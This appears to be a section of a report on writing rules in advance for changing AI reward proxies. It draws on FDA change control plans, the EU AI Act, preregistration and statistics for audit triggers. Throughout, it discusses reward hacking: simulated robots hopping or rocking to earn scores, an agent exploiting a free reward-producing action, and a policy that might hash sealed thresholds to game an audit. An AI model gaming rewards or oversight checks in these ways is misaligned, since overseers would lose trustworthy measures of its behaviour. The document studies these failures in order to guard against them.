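The FDA must authorise many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change normally needs a new review. This is awkward for AI devices, which manufacturers often want to retrain on new data. In December 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review.

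The agency explained what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's current version (2025), from August 2025, is also final and asks for the same three parts:

- a description of each planned change, including the performance the changed device should reach
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes
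- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

The protocol covers the collection of data, retraining, performance tests and updates to devices already in use. It says what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Its hypothetical examples show where the limits lie:

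| Device | Allowed under the plan | Probably needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Claiming to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Software for examining skin lesions | Running on other phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a particular group of patients and testing as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

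The ventilator example is the most relevant to reward proxies. The manufacturer may change the model under the plan, but the FDA wants another review if the manufacturer also changes the reference standard, which is the answer that testers treat as correct, such as a specialist's diagnosis. This prevents a company from making a disappointing update look better by choosing an easier test.

Manufacturers also have to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Suppose a plan allows sensitivity to fall by up to one percentage point. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the one before, ten updates that each lost 0.9 points would all pass, and sensitivity would fall by 9 points in total. The comparison with the original would stop this at the second update.

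If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record this and not release the change. However, it may repeat the test if its own analysis finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable when, for example, a server crashes during testing, but it also lets a company explain away an unwelcome result. The FDA says that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device unlawful to sell, and that the agency could seize it or go to court. Medical journals had no comparable sanction for authors who switched outcomes.

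An FDA change plan allows a manufacturer to make the planned changes but doesn't require it to. A LIBOR fallback clause, by contrast, took effect whether or not the parties still wanted it. An FDA-style plan would stop AI developers from making unplanned changes to a reward, but not from keeping a faulty reward too long.

Much of the structure could apply directly to AI training. The FDA's list of things a plan might change includes loss functions, which a model learns to minimise. But the test data for a device play no part in its training, and most of the devices in the FDA's examples produce an alarm, a label or a recommended setting, which testers can compare with a reference. A language model that writes long answers has far more ways to satisfy a judge without doing the task. And because the FDA wants specific changes, a plan can't include a fix for an exploit nobody has seen.

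The FDA has not settled how to regulate devices built on generative AI. In August it announced a discussion paper on them, open for public comment until 19 October (FDA, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the problem of devices that may keep changing after release, but it is neither guidance nor policy.

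### Predetermined changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements, and the system needs a new assessment after any substantial modification. Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

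The exception resembles the FDA's plans but is much less specific about what the provider must document. The Act's annex on documentation requires a detailed description of the changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. It has no equivalent of the FDA's protocol, which includes acceptance criteria for each change and a rule for failed tests. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider also does the assessment itself. The company that wants to make the changes can then be the only one to judge whether its plan is good enough. The LIBOR arrangement avoided this weakness by giving the decision to a regulator.

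Nobody knows yet how the exception will work in practice. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it adopted in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

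If a system keeps learning from its users, the provider could describe in advance how it will change the reward. The exception would then cover repairs for exploits the provider had foreseen. An optimiser is likely to find others, and repairing those could count as a substantial modification. Providers might describe their planned changes so broadly that almost any repair would fit, but such a plan would no longer limit what they could do. The exception applies only after release, so a company that replaces a reward while training a new model doesn't need it and can make the change without announcing it first.

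## Writing the rules for changing a proxy before training starts

Developers can write a change rule even if no regulator asks for one. Some AI researchers already follow a similar practice, preregistration, in which they record a study's hypotheses and methods before seeing its results. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, the journals and conferences that publish AI research don't require it. But several authors preregistered AI studies in 2026, and their records show what happens to a plan when the results are unexpected.

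### The parts of a change rule

A change rule needs eight parts. The table gives an invented example for a model that answers health questions and trains on an AI judge's scores.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Advice that physicians consider correct and that patients could safely follow |
| Held-out measure | Physicians' choices between pairs of fresh answers |
| Trigger | The judge agrees with the physicians on fewer than 70% of 400 pairs, twice in a row |
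| Action | Suspending, reweighting or replacing the score, depending on what a follow-up check finds |
| Acceptance test | Three trial runs with each new judge, with pass marks set in advance |
| Decision-maker | A named person who doesn't answer for the release date |
| Record | A dated public plan, with any secret values sealed |
| Unforeseen cases | Anyone on the team may suspend training, and only a dated amendment can restart it |

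Without a written goal, developers can redefine success as whatever the proxy measures. Changing the goal or the held-out measure should be harder than changing the proxy, for the same reason that the FDA wants a new review when a manufacturer changes its reference standard.

Developers have to check the held-out measure before relying on it. Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, preregistered four comparisons between versions of their company's system for writing social media posts. None gave a statistically significant result with an AI judge, and human reviewers found a difference in the same direction in only one of the four. The two original reviewers' main scores for new posts agreed no more than chance would predict. Neither the judge nor the reviewers would have made a good held-out measure without clearer scoring criteria.

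An established benchmark can be a poor measure too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined rewards that language models write and revise for simulated robots. On a benchmark for walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available score, and human raters considered all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple scripts that earned similar scores by making the robots hop backwards or rock in place.

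### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a format that covers several of these parts. Developers would keep a public document on what a system optimises and update it as the system changes. The document has six sections: basic details of the system, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions it affects, the technical implementation, evaluation, and maintenance.

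In the purpose section, developers list the metrics used in the reward. They separately list oversight metrics, which they monitor but don't train on, and explain why each one stays out of the reward. They also describe any known cases of reward hacking in similar systems. In the maintenance section, they state how often they will review the report and which events will prompt an earlier review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. A changelog records each update and the reason for it.

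Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through user feedback. They ask, among other things, how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who can veto its operation.

A Reward Report has a place for the goal, the held-out measure, the triggers and the record. But a trigger only prompts a review of the document, and the format has no acceptance test for a new reward. Developers can also revise the document at any time. To turn the report into a rule for changing the reward, they would have to attach an action to every trigger, add an acceptance test, and freeze a version before training.

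### Setting a trigger

In the health example, each audit compares the judge's choices with the physicians' on 400 new pairs of answers. The two normally agree on 75% of pairs, and agreement below 70% triggers an alarm. The measured agreement varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points. The threshold is 2.3 standard errors below 75%, so a single audit gives a false alarm about 1% of the time.

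Over a run with 20 independent audits, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces it to about 0.2%, and a large fall in agreement still sets off the trigger quickly:

| True agreement | Chance of an alarm in one audit | Chance of alarms in two successive audits | Average number of audits until two alarms in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1% | 0.01% | Over 9,000 |
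| 72% | 19% | 3.5% | 34 |
| 70% | 50% | 25% | 6 |
| 65% | 98% | 96% | 2.1 |

Requiring a second alarm delays the trigger. If audits take place every 50 training steps and agreement collapses just after one of them, the trigger fires about 100 steps later. Developers can halve this delay by running a second audit on 400 new pairs immediately after the first alarm. They should also save a copy of the policy at the first alarm, in case they need to return to it.

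This trigger would probably miss a small decline. After a fall from 75% to 72%, it would take 34 audits on average to go off, and the run has only 20. Detecting a three-point fall as reliably as a ten-point one would take about 4,400 pairs per audit, with a threshold of 73.5%. Even the smaller audits require 8,000 human comparisons over the run. Developers therefore have to decide before training how large a decline matters to them.

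The calculation also depends on an accurate figure for normal agreement. If the true figure is 73% rather than 75%, the chance of two false alarms in a row during the run rises from 0.2% to about 13%. A baseline estimated from 400 pairs could easily be off by that much. With 4,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points.

### Matching the action to the finding

An alarm shows that the judge and the physicians disagree more than usual, but not why. One option is to suspend the whole run at the second alarm, save the policy, and carry out a follow-up check. The plan would then assign an action to each likely finding:

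| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Agreement has fallen for one kind of question and is normal for the rest | Suspend the reward for that kind of question and resume training on the rest |
| One component of the score has stopped agreeing with the physicians | Reduce that component's weight by an amount fixed in advance, then check every held-out quality after a short trial run |
| The whole score now favours answers that the physicians reject | Replace the judge and return to a copy of the policy from before the decline |
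| Answers have become so alike that the physicians also disagree with one another | Keep the judge, record the reason and resume training |

The follow-up needs new data. If the original 400 pairs cover four kinds of question equally, each kind has only 100. With the same 70% threshold, each kind would have a 12% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm among the four would be 41%. Collecting 400 new pairs for each kind would bring the chance of a false alarm back to about 1% per kind.

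The evidence for these actions is uneven. Researchers have hardly tested switching off one kind of task, and reducing one bias can strengthen another. There is better evidence for returning to an earlier policy, as long as developers also remove any training data the faulty reward influenced.

### Testing a replacement

A cheap forecast can rule out some bad replacements before any training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* describes a method that needs only a sample of the current policy's answers, scored by both the old and the new reward model. The forecast is

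change in a feature ≈ κ · Cov(feature, new score − old score)

The feature can be an answer's length or the presence of headings, for example. Cov is the covariance among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and κ is a positive constant estimated from earlier runs. If long answers gain the most from the new scoring, training will tend to make answers longer than under the old reward model.

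In the earlier three-answer example, heavy training left a policy that gives 30% careful, 5% brief and 65% padded answers. Switching from the faulty scores to the true rewards changes the scores by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.7. The covariances are about +0.20 for careful answers, +0.02 for brief ones and −0.22 for padded ones, so we can expect careful answers to mostly replace padded ones.

The researchers fixed their forecasts before doing 54 training runs from six starting policies. For 20 changes, the forecasts from all six policies had the same sign, and all 20 went in the predicted direction. The forecasts explained 82% of the variation in how features changed after 200 steps. But these figures leave out two of the eight edits, which made answers so long that many hit the length limit.

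The same method ranked the edits well by how much they would widen the gap between proxy and gold scores over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking of the experimental edits had reversed, although the ranking of three real upgrades held. A good forecast therefore justifies trial runs but doesn't replace them. Developers should repeat the audit both soon after adopting a new proxy and much later, because a repaired reward may not fail until after long training, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in their insulin simulation.

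One trial run per candidate reward isn't enough. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, chance differences between training runs were larger than the differences between the rewards being compared. A thousand test answers from one run can't solve this problem, because they all depend on the same run. The plan should therefore set the number of runs as well as the number of test answers.

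The rules should also limit how many candidate replacements developers can test. Suppose the pass mark is 70% agreement on 400 pairs. A poor judge whose true agreement is 65% has about a 2% chance of passing, but if developers test ten such judges, the chance that at least one passes is about 17%. If no candidate passes, training on the affected tasks should stay suspended, since the old proxy has already failed.

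### Why a held-out measure wears out

A held-out measure becomes less informative each time developers use it to choose between changes. They keep the changes that score well on it, so their choices gradually favour whatever it overrates.

Part of the problem is luck. If developers try 100 equally good changes and judge all of them on the same 400 pairs, the best-looking one could appear about 5 points better than it is. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) may contain a real example. Two search methods each tried 120 rewards for agents in small grid worlds, one using earlier results to choose new candidates and the other choosing at random. Metoyer then retested the top three rewards from each method with new random seeds.

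All three finalists from the adaptive search did worse on the retest, with the best falling from 0.71 to 0.59, while all three from the random search improved. Every random-search finalist now beat every adaptive-search one, reversing the original order. Metoyer suspects that the adaptive search had picked finalists that scored well by luck, but notes that the new seeds may have affected the results.

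Limiting access to the held-out data slows this wear. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduces a procedure called Thresholdout. Analysts can study one set of data freely, but only a program has access to the held-out set. When they request an average, such as the share of answers a judge gets right, the program compares the two sets. If the averages are close, it returns the one from the open set, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out average with noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering.

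*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of misleading hypotheses this procedure can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size, so an analyst who generates many bad ideas soon makes it unusable. Developers who let an AI system propose hundreds of reward changes could easily do this. Stored answers also go out of date as the policy changes.

Collecting fresh answers at every audit solves both problems, but it doesn't remove any bias in the people who judge the answers. Developers can limit its influence by making few changes and by having the auditor tell them only whether an alarm went off. They can also reserve a second measure, judged by different people, to use once at the end of training. Zhao and colleagues adopted a similar rule. They limited the number of changes to their system before the test, and after seeing the results, they could not use the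 same tasks both to improve the system and to confirm the improvement.

### Who decides and what goes on record

A numerical trigger leaves little room for judgement, but someone still has to interpret the follow-up check and the trial runs. Stopping training should be easier than restarting it, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a broken proxy. In the health example, any team member may therefore suspend training, but only the named decision-maker may resume it. Anyone who overrules an alarm should have to give a written reason, since Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

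Developers can prove that they haven't changed a plan without publishing all of it in advance. Before training, they publish a hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. When they later reveal the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. To keep a threshold hidden until then, they need to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider, or a capable policy, could hash every plausible threshold and see which one matches. Developers also have to publish only one hash per run, so that there is only one official plan.

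The date on the rules has to come from outside the team. Metoyer uploaded the final search protocol to a public repository 58 seconds after locking it and before any search began. By contrast, *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) discloses that one amendment was saved before the analyses it covered began but uploaded only the next day, after some of them had finished. For those analyses, readers have to rely on the team's own version history.

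### When the plan has no rule

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) includes an unusually complete record of amendments to a study plan. The study tested whether language models invent more citations when a prompt asks for sources. Naboulsi registered the plan in May 2026 and later amended it 14 times. A table lists each amendment with its date and the evidence available at the time.

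The tenth amendment filled a gap in the plan. Naboulsi compared the prompt asking for citations with one asking only for length, to check whether any request for a longer answer would have the same effect. The plan had rules for interpreting the results if the citation prompt led to at least 5 percentage points more fabrication than the length prompt, or if the difference was smaller than 5 points. It had no rule for the length prompt leading to at least 5 points more, which a pilot study then suggested was the most likely result.

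Under Naboulsi's first draft of a new rule, no result would have counted against his hypothesis. After two critical reviews, he rewrote the rule so that the hypothesis would fail if the length prompt led to at least 5 points more fabrication than the citation prompt. He also had to specify how to calculate the difference, because the pilot data gave 2 points by one method and 7 by another. In the main study, the citation prompt led to 28 points more fabrication, so the new rule never applied.

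The twelfth amendment came from a trigger in the plan. Naboulsi had intended to accept a citation as real whenever an automatic database search classified it as real, unless more than 8% of these classifications were wrong. The error rate was 4.3% in the pilot, but a hand check in the main study found 8 errors among 20 citations. The sample was small, but the whole 95% confidence interval, 22% to 61%, was above the 8% limit. An AI judge then re-examined 6,852 citations and reclassified 27% of them as fabricated. Naboulsi reported the main comparison with the correction (a difference of 28 points) and without it (13 points), and the conclusion was the same.

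The plan did not account for other problems until later. Naboulsi had registered 23 models but tested only 12, and he recorded this in September, after seeing the main results. The AI judge also changed partway through the study. The share of citations it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, even after the judge went back to checking sources as thoroughly as before. Because the judge's records had no timestamps, Naboulsi had to reconstruct their order from their positions in a file.

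AI developers could use the same table for their own amendments and, like Naboulsi, report results under both the old and the new rule. They should also ask someone to look for outcomes that the new rule couldn't count as failures. During a training run, they may have to suspend the reward before writing the amendment.

### Incomplete, slow or easy to game

Nobody can list every exploit in advance, which is one objection to fixed rules. In Metoyer's study, the adaptive search selected a reward under a plan that was public from the start, but it never tested a candidate in an environment with a free action that reset the agent's needs and so produced reward. When Metoyer added this action to one task, the average success rate during training fell from 83% to 14%. A plan can't protect developers from an exploit that their tests leave out. But the trigger in the health example responds to any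 large fall in agreement with the physicians, so developers don't need to know the exploit beforehand.

Rules can also slow developers down. If each comparison takes a physician three minutes, an audit of 400 pairs takes 20 hours of work, or two hours for a team of ten. Trial runs of a replacement could take days. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers who use preregistration reported more stress and longer projects but still recommended it. Since anyone on the team can suspend training immediately, the rules mostly delay the decision to resume. That delay costs money, and developers may be tempted to set weak triggers to avoid it.

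The policy may learn to game the rule, though a sealed threshold and random audits make this harder. Developers may also game it, perhaps most easily by ignoring the plan and saying nothing. *RegCheck* (2026), which introduces a tool for comparing registered plans with finished papers, cites studies from many fields that found researchers often departed from their plans without disclosing it. Some researchers may not have noticed the changes, because checking is laborious.

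*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are quick and cheap, because researchers can keep trying variations until one works. The paper is responding to critics who see little value in preregistering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. The same reasoning applies to judges and reward weights, because rescoring stored answers takes so little time and money that a developer could test hundreds of versions and report the best. The paper also notes that preregistration still allows unplanned exploration, as long as researchers label it as unplanned.

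### No direct test of fixed rules

No published study seems to have compared reward changes that developers specified in advance with changes they made at their own discretion. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reported that all eight research teams that described their process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. It added that there was no known research on the consequences of doing so.

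Two later studies come closer. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six automated methods for revising rewards, giving each the same amount of policy training. It also tests 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. All six methods revise the reward after seeing results, so none represents a rule with fixed triggers and actions. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between reward functions with and without a metric of how well each one matched another person's preferences. The experiment varied the information people had when choosing a reward, but didn't test whether they commit to a rule beforehand.

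Researchers could directly test whether teams do better with a fixed rule or their own judgement. They would plant flaws in the rewards for a set of small training runs and randomly assign teams to one approach or the other, with the same audit budget for both groups. They would then compare the resulting policies using a gold score hidden from both groups. Some runs should have no planted flaw, so that researchers can measure how much each approach loses through needless changes.
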